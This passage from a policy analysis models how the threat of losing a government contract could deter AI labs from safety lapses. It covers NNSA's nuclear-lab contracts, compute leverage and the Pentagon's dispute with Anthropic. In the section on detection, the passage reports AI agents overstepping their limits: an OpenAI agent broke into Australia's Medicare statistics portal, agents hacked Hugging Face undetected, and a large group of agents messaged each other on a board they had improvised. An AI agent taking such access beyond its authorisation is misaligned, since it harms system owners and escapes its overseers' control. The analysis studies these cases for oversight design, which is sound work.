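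Some of the costs are nevertheless easy to believe. The failed competition for Y-12 and Pantex occupied the agency from 2020 to 2022 and produced no new contractor. When universities and companies spend millions of dollars on a bid, it takes up their executives' time too. The claim about promotions is specific enough for NNSA to check against staff records.

But the threat of replacing a contractor works partly because its top managers could lose their jobs, whereas its owners may return in another team. Removing that risk might keep good people in their posts, but it would also weaken the threat. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether managers think good work will protect them. If they expect a competition however well they perform, NNSA loses staff without getting better performance.

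Extensions tied to performance would also need fair ratings. Interviewees thought the existing ratings were subjective, opaque and too sensitive to the latest incident. The final report from headquarters could differ from what officials on site had told a laboratory all year. If the ratings were not good enough to determine a fee, they were no better suited to deciding who got five more years of work.

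Barela and colleagues suggested showing contractors a draft of each evaluation, without the score, so they could correct mistakes. This might make the ratings more accurate, but it would also give contractors a chance to argue away criticism that an official could not fully document.

### Longer terms and a calendar of competitions

NNSA soon began to make longer commitments. Triad's contract at Los Alamos had a base period ending in October 2023, followed by five one-year options. GovConWire, a news site on government contracts, reported that NNSA exercised all five at once, about a year before the base period ended. The agency said it had considered Triad's performance and current price. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thanked employees for the result in a message the laboratory published, and said he hoped it would bring stability.

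NNSA could have used its one-year options to reconsider Triad every year until 2028, but it exercised them together and gave up four of those decisions. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, an undated plan for the agency's eight sites, shows that the contracts at Sandia and Nevada were also already committed to their full ten years, with no options left.

Six of the eight contracts had been due to expire in 2026 or 2027, and NNSA did not think it or the bidders could handle so many competitions at once. It now plans to hold one roughly every other year, so each site would face a competition about once every 16 years. The provisional calendar puts the next one for Los Alamos in fiscal 2038, two decades after Triad won the contract.

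NNSA says it will change the calendar if a contractor's performance requires it, and each extension needs the approval of the Secretary of Energy. Contractors may doubt that NNSA would do this often, because if it can manage only one competition every two years, it cannot easily dismiss two companies that fail in the same year. On the other hand, better-prepared competitions may be less likely to collapse as the one for Y-12 and Pantex did. Rare threats of competition that NNSA can carry out may deter contractors more than frequent ones that it has to withdraw.

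Livermore is an example of the new approach. Its contract began in October 2007 and was due to end on 30 September 2026. In February 2024, NNSA announced that it intended to extend the contract without competition for five years, with an option for a sixth, and it did so that November. The University of California, a partner in the company that runs the laboratory, gives the new end date as 30 September 2031, or 2032 with the option, which matches NNSA's plan. The Department of Energy's July 2026 list still showed the old date.

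In its *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition* (2024), NNSA argued that a competition would not meaningfully improve performance or cost, and that changing contractors would probably increase costs and put its work at risk. It valued the Livermore extension at about $26.2 billion. With the option, the company will have run Livermore for 25 years after winning one competition. Three of its partners were also partners in the company that lost Los Alamos, and they kept Livermore for at least 13 years after that loss.

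NNSA then made a similar decision at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that Honeywell's subsidiary may now run Sandia until April 2037, again without competition, under an extension worth about $63.55 billion. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, NNSA is going ahead with the competition it had planned. In August 2026 it extended the incumbent's contract until September 2027 while it evaluates the bids (NNSA, 2026).

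NNSA accepted the advice on longer contracts more readily than the advice on fees. Its *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) still describes the agency's contracts with its laboratory and plant contractors as award-fee contracts, and the Department's list shows some award fee at all eight sites. The Pantex contract has a five-year base period and three five-year options, much as Barela and colleagues proposed, but it combines fixed and award fees.

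Nobody yet knows whether the changes improved performance. GAO's February 2025 audit covered the wider set of reforms. NNSA had drawn 15 reforms from the 2022 report and considered 11 of them complete, but by September 2024 it had disbanded the structure for reporting on them. GAO looked closely at six reforms in areas with a history of waste or mismanagement. Most of the plans for these six lacked proper goals, or a way to collect evidence and monitor progress. GAO warned that NNSA would not know whether the reforms had solved the problems or made fraud and waste more likely. NNSA accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

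## What an AI lab would lose if a public project dropped it

The company that lost the Los Alamos contract had no other business. An AI lab dropped by a public project could still sell its models to other customers, unless the project controlled something the lab needed for those sales.

### Los Alamos's fee and an AI lab's revenue

The Los Alamos contractor could have earned at most $63.4 million in fee in 2014. The best figures for an AI lab come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one unnamed person for a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $65 billion at the end of July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* uses the company's disclosures to report a run rate of about $71 billion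 at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

The October figure is almost 1,300 times the Los Alamos fee, but this ratio shows only the order of magnitude, because a fee is profit and a run rate is sales. Anthropic's run rate is about 33 times the expected annual sales at Los Alamos, where NNSA expected the last seven years to bring in about $17 billion of work, or $2.4 billion a year.

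Anthropic lost about $1.3 billion on its operations in the first three quarters of 2026, while a contractor on cost reimbursement could usually expect at least a small profit. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* gives an operating loss of $1.7 billion for the first quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a loss of $567 million for the third.

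A steady fee might appeal to a lab in that position if it were short of money, but Anthropic is not. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that it held about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June. Interest on this came to more than $1 billion in half a year, enough to match the Los Alamos fee in less than 12 days. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts its market value after the first day of trading at around $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect large profits later.

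### One customer among many

A public AI project would probably pay more than Los Alamos did. Suppose it reimburses $25 billion a year of a lab's costs and adds a fee of 2 per cent, roughly the rate at ORISE. The fee is then $500 million a year. Suppose also that the government detects half of all breaches and dismisses the lab for any it detects. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the lab will resist a temptation of up to $2.25 billion, which is about ten days of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate.

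Whether this is enough depends on what the lab could gain by breaking its word. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $830 million a month during October. If halting a training run delayed a rise of that size by three months, the lab would forgo about $2.5 billion in sales, or about $1.3 billion after paying for computing power, which cost Anthropic 48 per cent of its sales in the second quarter. A government that dismissed the lab for every breach it saw would deter it from carrying on with the run, but one that did so for only a fifth of them would not, because the limit would fall to $450 million.

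Even the $2.25 billion is probably too high, because a lab that leaves the project gets back its engineers and any of its own chips that it was using there. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that without enough computing power it may be unable to serve its customers adequately, and it has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for the use of chips. A lab in that position might earn more than 2 per cent by moving its people and chips to commercial work, and then it would lose nothing when the project dropped it.

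A slump in demand for AI would change this. Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, and it must pay for contracts it cannot cancel even if it doesn't use the computing power. If its customers left, a project that reimbursed some of these costs would be very valuable to it, much as defence companies value work that covers their overhead. The lab's fear of losing its place in the project would therefore vary with the AI market, which is unrelated to how carefully the government judges safety.

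### A supplier of scarce computing power

The government would have more leverage over a lab if it supplied something the lab could not easily buy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, use them to build a large cluster and train a frontier model on it. Labs, chip designers and cloud companies would take part, perhaps as subcontractors under one lead contractor, as in the Joint Strike Fighter programme. If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.

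Eventually, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the project first or, for a time, only to the project. Belfield would not ban private training runs. A lab outside the project could still train smaller models or build on the project's models.

The participating states would agree on the private partners before the pilot, and companies could withdraw. Belfield's description of the pilot and later expansion includes no standard a lab must meet to stay and no procedure for dropping one. But a project that decides on new funding with each generation of chips could also choose its labs again each time, far more often than NNSA plans to hold competitions for its sites.

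A dropped lab's loss would depend on whether it could get chips elsewhere. Suppose the project sells it computing power at the market price, for $10 billion a year. If the lab could replace this for 20 per cent more, losing its place would cost it $2 billion a year. If it could find no replacement, it would lose what it earned with the chips. At Anthropic's second-quarter ratio of sales to computing costs, $10 billion of computing power would bring in about $20.8 billion of sales, leaving $10.8 billion after paying for the computing. The loss would be lower than that, because those sales also have other costs, such as staff and marketing.

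Belfield expected the cost of frontier training to exclude almost every company except the technology giants and the labs allied with them. Anthropic's commitments suggest that a lab can now arrange enormous amounts of computing power without a government, although Anthropic buys much of its computing power from those giants. A project would have modest leverage over such a lab if it only offered cheaper chips, but strong leverage if chip makers could not sell the newest chips to anyone else.

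The project could also provide security. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal groups, and that companies might need help from intelligence agencies to withstand hostile states. A lab that was dropped might lose access to the project's protected data centres, and to any government data that nobody else held.

Belfield also suggests letting only developers that submit to regulation accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A regulator enforcing that rule could threaten a lab with much the same loss even if the lab had no government contract.

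### The only lawful route to the frontier

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals that would allow only a joint institution to train the largest models. Most set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Tolga Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP, and would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ altogether. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium for models above 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have a joint laboratory develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, which they do not define by computing power.

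These limits are low by current standards. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the consortium's threshold and 200 times that of Bilge's laboratory. Under either limit, private labs could no longer train models of the kind they now sell.

The United States might achieve something similar without a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, might let a government project take so much computing power that frontier training elsewhere became impossible. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The same law lets the government compel companies to accept some contracts, but a lab that joined only because it was forced to would hardly fear dismissal.

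A threshold that limits what private labs may train does not determine which labs would work for the joint institution, or how one of them could lose its place. None of the seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse lists for a centralised project concerns the choice of labs either.

A treaty could make the institution the only lawful route to training the most advanced models. Every lab, including those that joined the institution, would then lose the right to train such models independently on the day the treaty took effect. A lab that the institution later dropped would lose only what membership had brought it. The earlier loss, from the treaty itself, could be very large. Anthropic's prospectus says that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. If losing that ability halved the value of a $2 trillion company, its shareholders would lose $1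 trillion.

If members could sell the models they helped build, membership might account for most of a lab's value. If the institution kept the models and paid its members a fee, a lab would be in much the same position as the contractor at Los Alamos, however strict the ban on training models outside the project.

Belfield's partnership could provide the more valuable kind of membership. It might transfer a finished model to licensed companies or public agencies in the participating countries, and they could adapt it and sell access. A lab that lost its development work but kept its licence might not lose much, so the government could strengthen the threat of dropping it by making the licence depend on the lab's safety record too.

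The table compares the three forms of project. It uses the same assumptions as before about discounting, detection and dismissal.

| Form of project | What the lab would lose | Largest temptation it would resist |
|---|---|---|
| One customer among many | A fee of $500 million a year | $2.25 billion |
| Supplier of computing power, replaceable at a 20 per cent premium | $2 billion a year | $9 billion |
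| Supplier of computing power with no replacement | Up to $10.8 billion a year | Up to $49 billion |
| Only lawful route, and members may sell the models | Half of a $2 trillion market value | $500 billion |
| Only lawful route, and members earn only a fee | A fee of $500 million a year | $2.25 billion |

The figures are illustrative, but the last two rows suggest that the right to sell the models matters more than the legal monopoly. Belfield also thought companies would join willingly only if they could profit from frontier AI.

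A monopoly would also reduce the temptation itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A lab that pauses a training run today risks losing customers to a rival that carries on. If nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, a lab inside it would have less to fear from a delay, though it might still compete with the project's other labs.

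The largest penalty in the table might be too large to use. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value, and that no US government would want to crash the stock market.

### Shareholders, executives and researchers

Some people at a lab would lose more than others. A place in the project that brings in $500 million a year is worth about $4.5 billion to shareholders at the discount factor used here. That is 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's market value, and a share price can move by more than that in an ordinary day's trading. Outside shareholders who objected to losing the place could not outvote the seven co-founders, who keep 50.1 per cent of the votes.

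Unlike senior managers at a weapons laboratory, the lab's executives would usually keep their jobs, because the lab would still need them after it left a project. They would lose mainly through their shares. Belfield points out that much of the pay at AI companies is in shares, so executives' wealth depends on profiting from frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that the co-founders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, which at $83 each brought them almost $2 billion. The shares they still hold may be worth a great deal. Losing access to the newest chips or the right to sell frontier models could reduce that value, but losing a government fee would hardly affect it.

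Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models would have little to fear if their lab lost one customer, because it would still be training such models. But if the project had the best chips or the only legal right to train them, these researchers could move to whichever lab took over the work. The dropped lab's executives might worry more about losing them than about losing the fee.

Some researchers might prefer to stay outside the project. Belfield warns that protection against hostile states could mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and having to work in windowless rooms without personal devices. He expects such rules to seriously damage recruitment and retention.

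### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, stopped doing business with Anthropic, a leading AI lab. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, and the negotiations failed.

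*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation lets the Defense Department forbid its other contractors to use Claude in their work for it, so the government was threatening Anthropic's business with other companies as well as with the government itself.

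Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), confirmed on 5 March that the company had received the Department's letter and said it saw no choice but to go to court. He also said that the vast majority of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts.

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a California court found one designation invalid and ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that this ruling does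 not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

The company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

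The Department turned to other suppliers. In June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports. How much business Anthropic lost from defence contractors, or from customers who wanted to avoid trouble, is harder to know. The prospectus warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm", and that customers may delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

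The company kept growing despite any losses. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the dispute broke out, to $17.0 billion in the third. In the November share sale, investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer while the designation was still in force. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, so these figures do not show that the designation cost the company nothing.

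Even when Anthropic refused to give way, the full $200 million contract equalled only about 4 per cent of its first-quarter revenue. At the October rate, Anthropic earns more than $200 million in a day. Some private customers matter far more, with five providing roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. Many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

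The government could also use export controls to restrict Anthropic's sales abroad, which makes its threat stronger than if it could only stop buying. In June, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against an export control on its models. The Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two models at the end of the month, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

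The dispute supports the view that a lab with many customers can afford to lose the government's business. But it is a single case, and Anthropic had taken a public position that would have been hard to abandon. When the company listed its shares, Amodei said it would not bend "to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Another lab might have accepted the Department's terms to keep a contract of the same size.

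### Terms of use and safety

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over terms of use, which is different from dropping a lab because it develops AI unsafely. The Pentagon did not need an inspector to find Anthropic's two restrictions, because Anthropic was open about them, but a lab that skipped safety tests to save time would try to hide it.

The judges disagreed about how much this openness mattered. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the law was concerned with the company's actions, not its motives. They thought the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the Department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"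 is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Exclusion over safety would probably harm a lab's reputation more than exclusion over a refusal to do military work. A bank that uses Claude has no obvious reason to leave because Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons, but it would have one if the government had dropped Anthropic for concealing a dangerous test result. If customers providing 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue left, it would lose about $4 billion a year in sales at the October rate, eight times the $500 million fee in the example. Even a project that was only one customer among many might therefore be able to make a serious threat, provided that the public learned why it had dropped the lab, though a secret project might not be able to disclose the reason.

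Excluding labs over terms of use can also weaken the threat of excluding them over safety. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing in which 17 former officials argued that labs would be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Department disliked could lead to a designation. A lab also has less to protect if it expects to fall out with the government anyway. In the example with a $500 million fee, if the lab faced a 10 per cent annual chance of parting with the government over terms of use however safely it worked, the largest temptation it resists would fall from $2.25 billion to about $1.1 billion.

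## Whether the threat would work for safety in an AI project

The estimates for the different forms of project assumed that the government sees half of all breaches, drops the lab for every breach it sees, and never ends the project for other reasons. A real project would probably do worse on all three counts. Suppose that a place in it is worth $1 billion a year to the lab and that the discount factor is still 0.9. The government sees 30 per cent of breaches and drops the lab for 30 per cent of those. Each year the project has a 70 per cent chance of surviving to the next. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.7 gives 0.63, so the largest temptation the lab will resist is:

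0.3 × 0.3 × 0.63 ÷ (1 − 0.63) × $1 billion ≈ $153 million

Under the earlier assumptions, the limit for the same lab would be $4.5 billion. Nobody has measured these probabilities for an AI project, but an incident in Australia gives some idea of how a government finds out that a lab's safeguards have failed.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching websites and running code. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical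 spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the portal and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that these included aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's private data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Officials did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

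OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already said the government would investigate why its own systems missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

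If a government cannot find a lapse by itself, its chance of learning of one is the chance that the lab notices it multiplied by the chance that the lab then reports it. If a lab notices 60 per cent of its lapses and reports half of those, the government learns of 30 per cent, as assumed above.

Labs can miss very large lapses. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages in five days on a message board they had improvised. It also cautions that the public record of such incidents depends on what organisations choose to disclose.

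Even when a lab notices something, it decides whether to call it a security incident. OpenAI classified another episode, in which its models edited a wiki, as research instead of security. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE, it said it had historically treated such behaviour "largely as a research question". A contract that required the lab to report "security incidents" without defining them would leave that choice with the lab.

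Reports can arrive much faster than the one about Medicare did. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. But the alarm goes to OpenAI, and officials hear about it only if the company tells them.

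The government also has to be ready for the news. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting a US system called CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### Why a heavy penalty can reward concealment

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The company reported a break-in that officials might never have found, so the delay is weak evidence of concealment. But a contractor that could lose its place in a project would have a stronger reason to spend another month investigating before reporting, or to decide that the incident was research.

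Suppose the project starts dropping the lab for every lapse it learns of, instead of 30 per cent of them. The lab responds by reporting only a tenth of the lapses it notices, instead of half. The government now learns of 6 per cent of all lapses, and the largest temptation the lab resists falls from $153 million to about $102 million, even though the policy looks much stricter.

A lab that discovers a lapse has to weigh the risk of reporting it against the risk of hiding it. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden lapse on its own, and would then certainly drop the lab. The lab will report the lapse only if reporting carries no more than a 10 per cent chance of losing its place. This threshold stays the same however valuable the place is, because the lab would lose the same thing either way. A more valuable contract therefore gives a lab more reason to prevent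 lapses without giving it more reason to report them.

A project can get more reports by treating admitted lapses more gently than hidden ones. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) cites work by Kaplow and Shavell showing that the right mix of penalties can persuade firms to report their own harmful acts. In the example, the project would drop the lab for one in ten of the lapses it reports and for every hidden lapse that is discovered. With these chances of staying in the project, the lab's place has a present value of about $1.7 billion, so a lapse costs it an expected $170 million whether it reports or not. That is slightly more than the $153 million in the original example, and a slightly gentler penalty for reported lapses would give the lab a reason to report.

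The government's own ability to find lapses limits how strong this arrangement can be. If the chance of discovering a hidden lapse rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the project could drop the lab for up to 30 per cent of reported lapses without discouraging reports. The expected cost of a lapse would then rise to about $511 million. In *Censorship and Reputation*, Hauser (2023) models firms that can hide bad news from customers and finds something similar. The firm never invests in quality when hiding bad news is cheap, but quality can stay high when hiding it is moderately expensive.

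Inspectors could use technical checks that do not rely on the lab's honesty. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that the developer has not declared. The inspector learns nothing about the content of the work, so the check could expose a secret training run but could not show whether the lab skipped a safety test during a declared one.

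The best source of information about skipped tests is probably someone who works at the lab. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty that results from their tip, perhaps 10 to 30 per cent, as two US financial regulators do. It also recommends stronger protection, since 57 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation. Refusing a lab an extension brings in no money to share, so a project that relied on this penalty would have to pay the rewards from its own budget.

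### Warnings before anything has gone wrong

A public AI project would want to hear about danger before it causes harm. In Levitt and Snyder's model, a contractor works on a project and then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. If the buyer will let the project continue regardless of what the contractor reports, the contractor has no reason to lie, and the buyer can simply base the contractor's pay on the result.

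The buyer has to pay more for honest warnings if it may cancel the project after receiving one. Once the project is cancelled, the buyer can't use its result to judge whether the contractor worked hard. Levitt and Snyder conclude that a contractor that warns early should earn less than one whose project succeeds, but more than one whose project fails without warning. They also find that the buyer gains by committing in advance to continue some projects even when it expects them to lose money.

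That last piece of advice suits a product launch better than a dangerous training run, because in the model a failed project costs the buyer only money. A government could instead promise to keep the lab even if the run is stopped, though the lab might lose part of its fee for that run. The drawback is that a careless lab could also protect itself by giving a warning late in the run.

Some warnings will be false alarms, so more reporting is not always better. In *A dynamic model of censorship*, Sun (2024) studies an agent who can hide bad news from an evaluator with the power to fire them. The agent will hide the news if doing so secures a significantly longer stay. This hurts the evaluator when the news is conclusive, but may help when it is inconclusive, because good agents in the model hide inconclusive bad news more often than bad agents do, which makes the remaining news more informative.

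An odd test result from a new model is usually inconclusive. But Sun's finding concerns the decision to fire someone, and a project also needs odd test results to decide whether a training run is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore seems right to want reporting thresholds well below the danger level at which a project would pause. The project could leave such reports out of its decision on the contract, so that the lab would not lose its place over an ambiguous result.

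Aviation has a version of this separation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a European Union regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports with non-punitive treatment and requires officials to remove identifying details. That anonymity would be hard to copy in a project with two or three labs, because everyone would know whose model a report described. By contrast, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

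A legal duty to report would penalize silence independently of the contract. Australia is considering such a duty for cyber incidents involving AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter of a new US task force includes the question of whether to create such a duty.

A lab can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, and by October its search was costing more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government systems. Anthropic may have had the better record there. But if a project scored labs on the number of incidents they reported, it would also favour a lab that had searched less thoroughly.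 The project would do better to require labs to search and score them on the search, much as Acea scored precautions instead of deaths.

### Whether another lab could take over

Even a lab that expects the government to discover a lapse may not expect to lose its place, because few others could replace it. In 2024, Belfield thought that rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies worldwide. Some of those would be in countries the project excluded, and others might not want the work. But four teams bid to run Los Alamos, so replacement may be possible even with few capable labs.

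The handover would probably be harder than finding a bidder, and harder than at a nuclear laboratory, where the site and most of the staff stay in place. An AI project's most important equipment is its computers, and its main product is a set of model weights, the numbers set during training that are needed to run the model. The contract would have to specify who keeps the weights if the lab leaves.

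| Who keeps the weights | What the government loses by dropping the lab | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lab | The model, so a successor has to train another | Its future work in the project |
| Both | Much less, because a successor can use the model | Its future work in the project |
| Only the government | Much less, because a successor can use the model | Its future work and the use of a model it built |

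The threat to drop a lab is strongest if only the government keeps the model weights, because the lab then loses more from being dropped and the government loses less. But a lab that sells related models commercially would resist those terms, since a rival that took over the work could learn how the lab built them.

A successor with the weights and computers would still need people who understood how the lab had trained the model. Those researchers could return to the lab's commercial work instead of joining the successor, and many own shares in the lab. The contract could require the lab to let them join the successor, but it could not make them do so.

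The lab also has less to fear if the handover is slow, because the project might end before the successor takes over. If the handover were delayed by three years, as at Los Alamos, and the project had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year, the limit in the AI example would fall from $153 million to about $38 million.

### When several governments have to agree

In an international project, a government might be asked to vote against its own country's lab. Suppose that five governments decide together after a serious lapse. Four would each vote to drop the lab with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of one another, but the lab's home government would do so with a probability of only 20 per cent. If the decision must be unanimous, the chance of dropping the lab is:

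0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 8 per cent

If three votes are enough, the chance is about 85 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the lab resists temptations of up to about $42 million under the unanimity rule and $434 million under the majority rule. A country might refuse to join a project in which others could vote its lab out, so the founders may have to accept a somewhat weaker threat.

Countries that pay for a joint project often expect work for their own companies in return. The European Space Agency tries to give each member state's companies contracts in proportion to what that state pays in. Under such a rule, an agency that drops a company owes that company's country other work, and if the country has no other suitable company, the agency has little choice but to keep the original one.

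A dominant member can still force an exclusion. In 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the Joint Strike Fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft. The decision had nothing to do with the quality of their work, so it shows that an international project can remove a country's companies, but not that partners would do so because a company had been careless.

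### How soon the lab expects the project to end

A project to build artificial general intelligence has a natural end point. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some experts expect such AI before the end of the decade, and advises the project's leaders to plan from the start for what follows. A lab that shares this expectation may count on only a few more renewals. If the arrangement has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year, the lab can expect 2.3 more years on average.

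The table compares the loss of the lab's place with a $60 million cut in its fee, about the size of the fee the Los Alamos contractor lost in 2014. In both cases the government sees 30 per cent of breaches. It cuts the fee for every breach it sees, but drops the lab for only 30 per cent of them.

| Chance that the project survives to the next year | Largest temptation deterred by the risk of losing the place | Largest temptation deterred by the fee cut |
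|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $384 million | $18 million |
| 70 per cent | $153 million | $18 million |
| 50 per cent | $74 million | $18 million |
| 30 per cent | $33 million | $18 million |
| 10 per cent | $9 million | $18 million |

The fee cut is the stronger deterrent only when the project's chance of surviving another year is below about 19 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on the size of the cut. At a survival chance of 70 per cent, a cut of about $511 million would deter as much as the risk of losing a place worth $1 billion a year, because the lab could be sure that the cut would follow any breach the government saw. The comparison therefore favours contract time partly because government fees are usually small.

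Neither penalty would deter a breach that gained a lab $2 billion, which is about what Anthropic might lose if it delayed a new model by three months. Using both would deter only breaches that gained the lab up to $171 million. Even if the government saw every breach and always dropped the lab, that limit would be $1.7 billion at a survival chance of 70 per cent.

Some ordinary safety work also costs so much that these penalties would not deter a lab from skipping it. If OpenAI's search of its old records continued for a year at $500,000 a day, it would cost more than $180 million. A lab that risked losing only its place in the project would save money by skipping such a search, so it would need other reasons to do it.

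Another reason the last stage of the project could be the most dangerous is that a lab close to a breakthrough has the most to gain by avoiding delay, and the government has the most to lose by replacing it. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studies contractors that can lie about setbacks. In its model, the sponsor gets honest reports by offering a flexible deadline and a reward for completion. It responds to late setbacks by choosing at random between cancellation and an extension. A sponsor that can't commit to this random choice gives the contractor more time. A government in a hurry to finish would find that commitment especially hard to keep.

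Money that the government holds back until after the project can partly replace future work as an incentive. Suppose the government owes the lab $500 million in two years and will refuse to pay if it finds a breach. This would deter a breach that gains the lab up to about $122 million, whatever the project's chance of surviving, as long as the lab trusts the government to pay if the lab's record is good. The delay also gives officials two more years to discover a breach.

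### Terms that would strengthen the threat

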